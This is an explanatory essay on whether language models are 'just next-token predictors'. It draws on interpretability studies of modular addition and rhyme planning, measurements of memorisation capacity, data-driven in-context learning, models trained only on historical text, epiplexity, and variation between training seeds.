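It is one thing to say that the objective leaves traces in a model's behaviour. The deflation claim is much stronger, and people often support it with an argument like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. When the model runs, it does nothing but arithmetic on matrices, which are grids of numbers.
3. Therefore it only predicts tokens, and has no further abilities worth describing.

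The first premise is true of a base model but incomplete for an assistant. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that most current models also go through post-training, although prediction still accounts for the vast majority of the training data and computing power.

The second premise is nearly right. A sequence of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one, so a network that only multiplied matrices would gain nothing from having many layers. Networks therefore do other simple arithmetic between the multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

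A language model only predicts tokens in the sense that each run of the network produces probabilities for the next one. But some tokens are hard to predict without a further ability. To give "51" a high probability after "17 + 34 =", and to do as well on sums that were not in its training text, a model needs some way of adding. "Predicting the token" and "adding the numbers" then describe the same process, so the second description can be true even though the first is.

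Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the Redescription Fallacy: concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms that do not mention the ability. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of firing neurons. The argument from matrix arithmetic needs the extra premise that no arrangement of such operations could produce the ability in question. That premise may be true for some abilities, but it needs its own evidence.

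Hussain and colleagues call the same habit of thought "Justaism" (pronounced "just-a-ism"), a pejorative label they credit to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They distinguish dismissing a model because its objective is simple ("it's just a next-token predictor") from dismissing it because of the kind of thing it is ("it's just a machine").

Hussain and colleagues use a deliberately silly comparison to answer the claim that language models are "just next-token predictors" because of their training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, so by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers". Yet people can do mathematics, so a simple objective does not guarantee a simple system. Hussain and colleagues accept that the cases differ, since our ancestors had to compete for resources and may have faced a richer environment than a collection of online text.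 These differences could explain why evolution produced minds and next-token prediction did not, but anyone making that argument has to include them rather than rely on the word "just".

The claim that language models lack cognition because they are machines is true by definition if "cognition" means something that only humans have. Hussain and colleagues reply that such a definition would also have kept biologists from learning about animal minds. A milder version of the claim is that attributing thought to a machine requires very strong evidence, because people do it too easily, as ELIZA's users did. Hussain and colleagues share this worry but point to an opposite bias, the tendency to regard human abilities as unique. They take no position on whether language models have cognition.

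In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander diagnoses the error as a confusion of levels. The comparison with humans can be set out as follows:

| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies, in pursuit of profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
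| What it learns | Knowledge and methods, such as carrying the one | Whatever knowledge and methods improve prediction |
| What carries this out | Neurons and synapses | Weights and arithmetic |

Alexander argues that "next-token predictor" describes how a model learned, not what happens inside it when it answers. Similarly, a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction or about predicting what a teacher will say next, even if both helped to shape the person's brain.

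The comparison relies partly on predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input. A reader who doubts that theory can drop the second row, because the comparison with evolution makes the same logical point. Alexander also suggests that, at the level of what they have learned, both humans and AI systems engage in something like normal thinking. This claim does not follow from the analogy, because it is about what particular models have learned, and the only way to check it is to examine those models.

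Alexander gives a surprising example of what training can produce. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is purely next-token prediction. They found that the network represents quantities such as its position in the line as points along curves that twist through six dimensions, and compares those quantities by, in effect, rotating the curves. The training objective rewarded correct predictions of the break but did not specify this method.

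The cipher experiments found traces of next-token prediction even in tasks that have nothing to do with guessing likely text. Some defenders of language models therefore go too far when they separate training from use. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, treat next-token prediction as a method of acquiring language that implies nothing about how a model then uses it. They are right that it sets no obvious ceiling on ability, and they note that a model's loss poorly predicts its performance on reasoning tests.

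### Who has to show what

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes a more careful case for keeping next-token prediction in mind. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a model that answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who was the first person to walk on the Moon. Shanahan writes that, strictly speaking, the model is being asked which words are likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of a vast body of text. Because users who forget this may rely on abilities the system lacks, Shanahan recommends regularly recalling how these systems work and taking care with words such as "knows" and "believes".

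Studying a model's mechanism often helps explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41". This inconsistency explains much of why such models struggled with arithmetic on longer numbers. Thinking of the model as bad at math would not have led anyone to that explanation.

Shanahan's caution also raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. It is uncontroversial that a model outputs probable tokens, but anyone who says that it plans or reasons is making a further claim and should support it. Millière and Buckner accept this burden. They start from Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It converses perfectly by looking up stored, sensible replies to everything a judge might say. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat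 the idea that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, to be rejected only if there is evidence against it.

Millière and Buckner take seriously the hypothesis that language models are Blockheads, systems that only look up stored answers, because neural networks are very good at memorising. Researchers have trained networks to reproduce random labels for millions of examples, where there was no rule to learn. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of ability if the question may have been in the training data. Millière and Buckner nevertheless conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can also combine patterns flexibly to produce new text.

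Both sides need evidence. Hussain and colleagues observe that critics who call a model's answers mere memorisation often give no evidence of how much it relies on memory. "It only looks things up" is also a testable claim about a mechanism. A lookup table fails on questions whose answers it does not contain, yet in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mentions that result but still puts "reasoning" in quotation marks, because a correct answer does not show how a model reached it. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the network.

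### Two ways to add on a clock

A clear example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do modular addition. Transformers are the type of network used in current language models, though this one was far smaller than any commercial model. Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network worked with 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and trained on about 30% of them.

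The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on nearly all the others, much as a lookup table would. Thousands of updates later, it began to get the remaining sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The training objective was the same throughout, and prediction error on the training sums was already very low when the network had only memorised them. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change largely to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours a compact general method over thousands of memorised answers. Knowing the training code thus helps explain why the network learned a general method, but it doesn't identify that method.

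To do that, they examined the weights and the network's internal activity. The network had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each number n would sit at an angle of n × 30°, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the angle of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

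For 9 + 5, the angles are 270° and 150°. The cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°, which is the position of 2.

The network still has to turn this angle into an answer. It scores each candidate c by the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of c. That cosine is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise. But with 113 numbers on one circle, an answer wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles at once, and the numbers wrap round each one a different number of times. On a circle that they wrap round 35 times, an answer wrong by one scores −0.37. An answer wrong by 42 scores 0.998 there, but only −0.69 on the original circle. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, and adding the scores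 makes it stand out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles.

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's activity. When they removed the parts that corresponded to those circles, the network's performance collapsed, while removing the rest did little harm. Describing the network as matrix arithmetic is still correct, but they needed the description in terms of rotation to know which parts to remove.

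*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then described a second solution to the same task. It named the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A network using the Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it first averages the positions of the two numbers to get their midpoint. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The lines divide the disc like cuts in a pizza, and the network finds the sum by identifying the line that the midpoint is on.

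A network that uses the Pizza gives weaker scores on a circle where the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. For example, 10 and 4 also add up to 2 on a clock, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. The network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. The Clock doesn't have this weakness, so Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's scores depended on the distance between the two numbers.

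Standard transformers tended to learn the Clock. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when the researchers disabled the flexible part of attention, which lets a transformer vary how it combines different parts of its input. Changing the random starting weights could also change which method a network learned, and some networks ran several methods in parallel.

The objective and the data were the same in every case, so they were not enough to identify the algorithm. A defender of the code-only view can fairly reply that attention is part of the architecture, and so of the training code. But the starting weights also affected the algorithm, so the code is not always enough either. These results from tiny networks trained on one well-defined mathematical task show that prediction training can produce a definite algorithm that nobody wrote. They don't show that every ability of a large model has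 such a simple explanation.

### Planning a rhyme

Evidence from a large model is messier. The rhyme experiment that Batson described comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time. The experiment bears directly on the deflationary argument because a system that outputs one token at a time might seem unable to plan ahead.

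Individual units in such a model are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation, using features that more often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular word. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew a diagram of the likely steps. They then tested the diagram by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

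In the carrot couplet, the features that were active before the second line began affected the middle of that line as well as its rhyme. The "rabbit" feature made the word "like" more probable there, which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit.

The interventions provide the stronger evidence. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". With "green" inserted, it ended the line with "freeing it from the garden's green". The earlier words changed to suit the new ending. If the model had looked for a rhyme only at the last word, the interventions should have changed only that word.

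Planning of this kind is compatible with the training objective. The loss scores each token separately, but poets often choose words in the middle of a line to fit the rhyme at the end. A model that represents the rhyme early can therefore predict those words better.

The method has serious limits. The second network imitates the model imperfectly, so each diagram contains some unexplained activity. The method also shows what attention passes from one part of the text to another, but not why. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are mostly these successes, and even their diagrams capture only part of the computation.

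The word "planning" also needs the care that Shanahan recommends. The experiment supports the claim that the model represented a possible final word before it began the line, and that this representation influenced the rest of the line. It does not show that the model deliberated about the poem, or that it plans the same way when it writes an essay or a computer program.

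## What the training data contribute

A network that does clock arithmetic needs only the right method. A commercial language model is trained on text about wars, recipes, court cases and celebrities, and no method can derive the facts in that text. To find out how much of the finished model comes from the text, researchers can compare the length of the training code with the amount of information the weights can hold, or they can keep the code the same, change the text and see how the model changes.

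### Counting the bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most the combined length of the code, the data and the seed, plus a constant. This bound can use the compressed length of the data, because a program could decompress them before training.

A network can compress its own training data as it learns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains how. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first stretch of text using the network's probabilities. A token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The receiver decodes the text, both train their networks on it, and they move on to the next stretch. At the end the receiver has all the text and the trained weights.

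The length of the encoded training data is the training loss summed over every token and converted to bits. Open-1B finished with a loss of 2.58, which is 3.7 bits per token. At that rate, its 450 billion tokens would take about 1.7 trillion bits, and the actual total would be somewhat more because the loss was higher early on. The seed, 42, takes six bits. A 200-line program with 50 characters to a line takes 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits.

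This sum gives only an upper limit. At 16 bits each, Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights would take up 26 billion bits, so they cannot contain most of those 1.7 trillion bits. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much weights can hold by training small transformers on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model gave every token in a string a probability of one half, encoding the string would take only 64 bits, and the researchers would count the other 640 as memorised.

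As each model was trained on larger sets of strings, the total it memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights can store about 5.4 billion bits, some 67,000 times the length of the 10-kilobyte program. Even if 10 megabytes of software libraries are counted as part of the code, the code is only 1.5% of that capacity. *microgpt* is unusual in having more code than its weights can store. At the same rate, its 4,192 weights could store about 15,000 bits, which is less than the length of the program that trains them.

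The figure of 5.4 billion bits is an extrapolation, because the models in the capacity experiments had at most 20 million weights. Morris and colleagues did train a model with 1.5 billion weights, but used it to test a formula that predicts, from a model's capacity and the size of its training set, how well an outsider can tell whether a given passage was in that set. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three sizes of training set, and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This agreement gives the extrapolation some indirect support.

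Other experiments have found lower rates. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when training repeated each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight in a random-data experiment on another family of transformers. Even at that rate, a model with 1.5 billion weights could store 15,000 times as much as the program contains.

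Capacity measures how much a model can store, not what a particular model contains. A model trained on random strings fills its storage with them because they have no patterns to learn. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text instead, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Models trained on more text than that stored less information about particular passages and became better at predicting new ones. Commercial models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text.

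A small share of the bits can also have a large effect. The update rule subtracts the gradient from the weights. Changing that minus sign to a plus would alter one character of the code, or 8 bits, but training would make the right words less probable. Counting bits shows that a short program cannot contain everything the weights can store, but it does not show how much of a model's behaviour is due to each ingredient.

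### The same code with different data

A better way to find out what data do is to change them and keep everything else the same. Researchers have studied in-context learning this way. Given a few examples of a new task in the prompt, a language model will often do the task correctly, although its weights have not changed. This ability attracted attention with GPT-3 in 2020, and nobody had designed the architecture or the training objective to produce it.

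Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that in-context learning arises partly from the statistics of language. Words come in clusters, so an article that mentions a walrus once will probably mention it again. Most words are rare, and many have several meanings. To vary these properties one at a time, the researchers replaced text with pictures of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people.

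A transformer received eight characters, each followed by its number, and then a ninth character whose number it had to predict. Each character kept the same number throughout training. The model could therefore succeed either by storing the number in its weights or, if the same character had appeared earlier in the sequence, by copying the number from there, which is a form of in-context learning. To find out which method a model used, the researchers showed it two characters that were not in the training data, with the numbers 0 and 1 assigned to them at random. The model had no stored numbers for these characters, so without in-context learning it would score 50%.

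Transformers learned to use the context only when the characters in the training data came in clusters and there were many different characters, each of them rare. In-context learning grew stronger when the number of characters was raised from 100 to 1,600, when each character was given several possible numbers, or when the drawings of each character were more varied. These changes plausibly help because they make memorising harder or less useful, while clustering makes it worthwhile to look back at the context.

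In most of these experiments, the models that used the context well were poor at remembering the training characters. Large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some characters much more common than others, according to the formula

frequency of the character with rank r ∝ 1/r^α

When α was 0, all characters were equally common, and the models relied on context alone. When α was large, they memorised the most common characters and lost the ability to use context. At α = 1, where the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first, they memorised the most common characters and could still use context. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this formula with α close to 1.

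The training objective was the same in all these experiments, so it cannot explain why some transformers learned from context and others did not. Favourable data alone were not enough, though. The researchers also trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. These networks had the same depth and number of weights as the transformer and were trained on the same data, but they never did better than chance at in-context learning under any of the many training settings the researchers tried.

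Ordinary text has these properties, and the experiment shows that they can produce in-context learning. It used small networks and pictures, so it doesn't prove that they did so in GPT-3.

Changing the training text can also raise one ability and lower another. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained matching pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model was trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose sentences average 20 words, and the other on BabyLM, whose sentences average 7.5. BabyLM is a collection that includes dialogue, simple encyclopedia articles and speech to children, such as "does the monkey know how to drive the train?"

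The BabyLM models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in all 20 comparisons. The Britannica models were better at keeping track of objects in 18 of the 20, for example by working out what a box contains after a series of moves. In the main comparison, with 10 million words of training text, BabyLM led by 7.6 percentage points on grammar and Britannica by 19.6 on tracking. With 37 million words, BabyLM led by 10.6 points on grammar and Britannica by 4.9 on tracking.

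The grammar result is more reliable than the tracking result. Vaira and colleagues ran each comparison with only two seeds, and for one type of model, the Britannica-trained version led on tracking by 3 points with one seed and trailed by 6.5 with the other. The models' vocabularies also differed, because each was built from that model's own training text.

### Models trained on old text

Some historians want models without knowledge of events after the period they are studying. A model trained on today's web has learned how the crises of the 1930s ended, and no prompt can fully remove that knowledge. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that they and their colleagues in Zurich trained only on text from before cut-off dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. They say that such models reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements of their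 period more reliably, but give no figures.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its architecture follows that of Llama 3, Meta's family of modern models. They gave several models short descriptions of 2,344 historical events and measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode them. A higher number means the model assigned the description a lower probability. For TypewriterLM and other historical models, the number rose around the cut-off date and stayed higher afterwards. For a Llama model of similar size, it stayed flat across three centuries.

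The other project comes closer to a controlled experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, trained on text from the web. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as doubtful and describe the world of 2026 as one of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

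The twin did better than talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half, and the two models did about equally well on core language and number tasks. The date of the text does not account for the whole difference. The team warns on the project's code page, talkie-lm, that the two collections also cover different subjects. Digitized old books also contain scanning errors, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

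The wording of a test matters as well. Luo and colleagues took questions that ask for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, removed those that depended on modern life, and had a language model rewrite the rest in older prose. "Baking cookies", for instance, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Model | Latest training text | Modern wording | Older wording |
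|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

All the changes except talkie's were statistically significant. Two historical models improved and both modern ones got worse, whereas every model's score should have moved in the same direction if the rewriting had simply made the questions easier or harder.

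Mistakes in the training data show up in a model's answers. An earlier version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 because its filter had missed some later text. TypewriterLM produced facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to long-running publications that a library had catalogued under the year they began, so volumes from decades later passed as text from before 1913. Studying the training code would not have explained these answers.

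Small fine-tuning sets, which are added last, often have an effect out of proportion to their size. Fine-tuning TypewriterLM on about 1,000 examples, with answers taken from historical sources, raised the share of pre-1913 events it could describe correctly from 6.1% to 20.5%, probably mainly by teaching the model to answer questions with what it had already learned.

Training a model on old text does not produce a person from the past. Göttlich and colleagues relay a warning that such models reflect which documents survived and were digitised. Talkie's training text also spans a century, and *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found Talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a particular decade.

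The training text also does not set an exact limit on what a model can do. Levine and colleagues gave talkie some examples of Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930, along with a function that encodes a message with a shift cipher. Talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its successes were all very simple programs or small edits to the examples, and modern models did far better. Still, talkie had learned something from the old text that it could apply to a task the text could not have contained.

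### The opposite overstatement

James Betker argues in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that a model's behaviour is determined by "your dataset, nothing else". Betker had trained many generative models during almost a year at OpenAI and noticed how similar the results were. Given the same data, enough weights and enough training time, different designs of image generator produced the same images. Betker also concluded that names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to datasets rather than weights.

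Betker's post is a few paragraphs based on experience. It includes no measurements, and most of its examples are about images. The observation may well be right for the models Betker compared, which were large, well-trained networks with designs that already worked. Among such networks, changing the data may easily matter more than changing the architecture.

The phrase "nothing else" goes too far. Betker's claim depends on having enough weights and enough training, and neither is a property of the dataset. Morris and colleagues showed that a set of passages one model can memorise completely will exceed the capacity of a smaller one, so the number of weights matters. Chan and colleagues showed that transformers learned to use context from data on which their recurrent networks failed to, so architecture matters too. Betker could reply that a recurrent network with more weights or more training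 would also have learned to use context. Perhaps it would, but if any difference between two models can be explained by saying that one didn't have "enough", no experiment could refute the claim.

The networks in "The Clock and the Pizza" are weaker evidence against Betker's claim, which is about behaviour. They learned different methods from the same sums but gave mostly the same answers. A dataset also leaves many questions open, because several rules can fit the same examples and disagree about a new one. Something other than the examples then has to determine which rule the model learns.

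It can be unclear what counts as "the same dataset", because the order of information within each record can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second format is harder to predict, because working out how a position arose is harder than following moves to their result. After further training on two new tasks, the models trained on the second format were equally good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

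Betker, like proponents of the code-only view, attributes to one ingredient a result that needs several. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, in-context learning appeared only when the network was a transformer and the training data were favourable, so there is no general answer to which of the two produced the ability.

### Skill without human data

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, is a harder case for the view that a model's content comes from its data. It too learned by self-play, without any human games, and became better than any human at chess as well as Go. Its code and the rules of the games are short, yet its weights take up megabytes and seem to contain a great deal about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

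AlphaZero does train on data, namely the games it plays, but this reply doesn't go far enough. The program generates those games itself, so they add nothing to the length of its shortest description. If K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and f is any computation, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant

AlphaZero's training program, the game's rules and the random seed are all short. Together they determine the finished weights, so the weights must have a short description too. If we measure learning by the length of that description, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, however well it plays.

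Finzi and colleagues argue that this measure is the wrong one for the question. Kolmogorov's definition ignores how long a program takes to run, so it treats a chess rulebook and a strong chess player as nearly the same thing. For anyone with limited computing power, they are very different. The researchers therefore define information relative to an observer who has only a limited amount of computing time, T. Among all programs P that can predict the data X within that time, they choose the one that minimises

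length of P + average value of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the predicting program, and the second is the number of bits still needed to encode the data with that program. When their sum is smallest, the first term measures the structure that the observer can extract from the data, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The second measures what still looks random to this observer.

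A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have little epiplexity and little apparent randomness, because a very short program predicts them perfectly. A million digits from a good pseudorandom generator have almost no epiplexity but about a million bits of apparent randomness, even though a short program and a seed produced them. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random strings, which computers normally generate from a short seed. By Kolmogorov's measure, such strings contain hardly any information, but the transformers had no practical way to discover the seed, so they had to store the strings.

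An experiment with cellular automata illustrates this idea, using rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a complete rule. The researchers trained transformers to predict the row 48 steps later from the starting row.

| Rule | What happened in training | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
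|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss quickly fell as far as it could | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly as training continued | Medium | High |

Rules 15, 30 and 54 are each eight bits long, and rule 30 differs from each of the other two by two bits. The length of a program therefore doesn't indicate how much a model can learn from the program's output. This is a counterexample to the deflation claim that a model must be simple because its code is short and simple.

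In this sense, computation can create information. Running rule 54 doesn't break the inequality above, because someone with unlimited computing power could always recover the result from the rule and the starting row. But it produces patterns that an observer with limited power can learn and use but could not have found by reading the rule. Giving the observer more power can make the patterns unnecessary. In another experiment with rule 54, some models worked out the intermediate rows instead of jumping to the last one. Above a certain amount of computation, these models did better, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then fell sharply.

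A model may also have to learn more than the process that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues borrow the example of a murder mystery from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. An author can choose the murderer before planting the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name at the end of the book has to work it out from the clues. The researchers built a simple version with sequences of eight symbols. A table gave the probability of each symbol following another, and they hid part of it from the model. The program that generated the sequences only had to look up the probabilities in the table. The model had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, and its loss indicated that it learned to do both.

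Epiplexity is difficult to measure because nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it with trained neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up, over all the training tokens, how far the loss was above its final value. If a model trained on a billion tokens with a loss that averaged 0.14 bits per token above the final one, the estimate would be 140 million bits. The researchers say this method is not rigorous. Their stricter method usually gives a figure several times smaller, although the two tend to rank datasets in the same order. A high figure doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

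Their estimates for real data help to explain why text is such good training material. For equal numbers of tokens, web text had the most epiplexity (learnable structure), followed by chess games and then small photographs. Structure was only a tiny part of the total information in every case, and more than 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail. Most of the 1.7 trillion bits in Open-1B's compressed text are probably unpredictable detail too, such as which of several equally good words a writer chose.

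AlphaZero partly supports the code-only view, since the code, the rules and the seed are almost enough to determine its weights. But nobody can learn from them which openings the network plays most often without running the training. So the claim that the code explains the model fails even where the claim that the model is nothing but its code is closest to true.

Language models cannot learn everything they know the way AlphaZero did. The rules of chess fit inside a program, and everything AlphaZero learned follows from them. Neither the facts in Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example nor the result of the 1936 US election follows from any short set of rules. Developers can improve a model's abilities with training text generated by computation. As with AlphaZero, the computation can bring out structure that was implicit in what the model had already learned. But however much a version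 of talkie with no leaks in its data wrote about 1936, its makers would still need a document from after the election to know whether it had named the right winner.

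## How chance and the order of training shape a model

Two training runs with the same code and text can produce different models if they start from different random weights or use the examples in a different order, both of which depend on the seed. Such training is called path-dependent.

Two seeds almost always produce different weights, but this matters little if the two models behave alike. Researchers therefore study one property at a time by training the same network several times, changing only the seed, and measuring how much the property varies among the finished models. The code and data are enough to predict a property that hardly varies, but an explanation of one that varies a lot has to include what happened during the run.

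### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words rather than predicting the next one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) added a small, untrained classifier to each of 100 copies of one trained BERT. They then fine-tuned each copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

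Judged only by their results on a standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs, the copies looked interchangeable. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

The researchers then used a test designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to label a sentence as implied by another whenever the other contains all its words. A model that uses this shortcut will label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. On sentences with an extra phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", it ranged from 4% to 76%. The copies also shared weaknesses. None got more than 4% right on passive sentences, where the correct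 answer is, for example, that "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor".

McCoy and colleagues think the copies differed because the loss has many local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve. If the shortcut works on nearly all the training examples, then weights that use it have almost the same loss as weights that track grammar, and small chance differences determine which kind a run reaches. Later work supports this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used syntax and the copies that matched words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

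Some differences in score between runs come from the choice of test questions rather than from the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a different task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, mostly because of the particular questions in the test. With an unlimited supply of similar questions, the standard deviation would be an estimated 0.21 points. For the larger model, the estimate fell only from 2.24 points to 2.08, so most of the variation came from differences in quality between its runs. A spread from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions.

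### Repeating pretraining with new seeds

All 100 copies started from the same trained BERT. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the results would vary even more if someone also repeated BERT's original training. Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining many times, but van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did so for small models that predict the next token. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. All 50 runs used the same collection of about 300 billion tokens of English, and the seed determined each run's starting weights and the order of its documents.

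Most of the measurements varied little between seeds. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on eight tests, although on four of these no model did better than chance. Small classifiers trained to read information such as parts of speech, names and topics from the networks' internal activity also worked about equally well for every seed. The models began to answer better than chance around training step 1,000 of 143,000, regardless of seed.

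The models agreed less about individual questions. To measure this, the researchers used a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models at first settled on the same wrong default answers, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. So two models can have nearly equal scores but make quite different mistakes.

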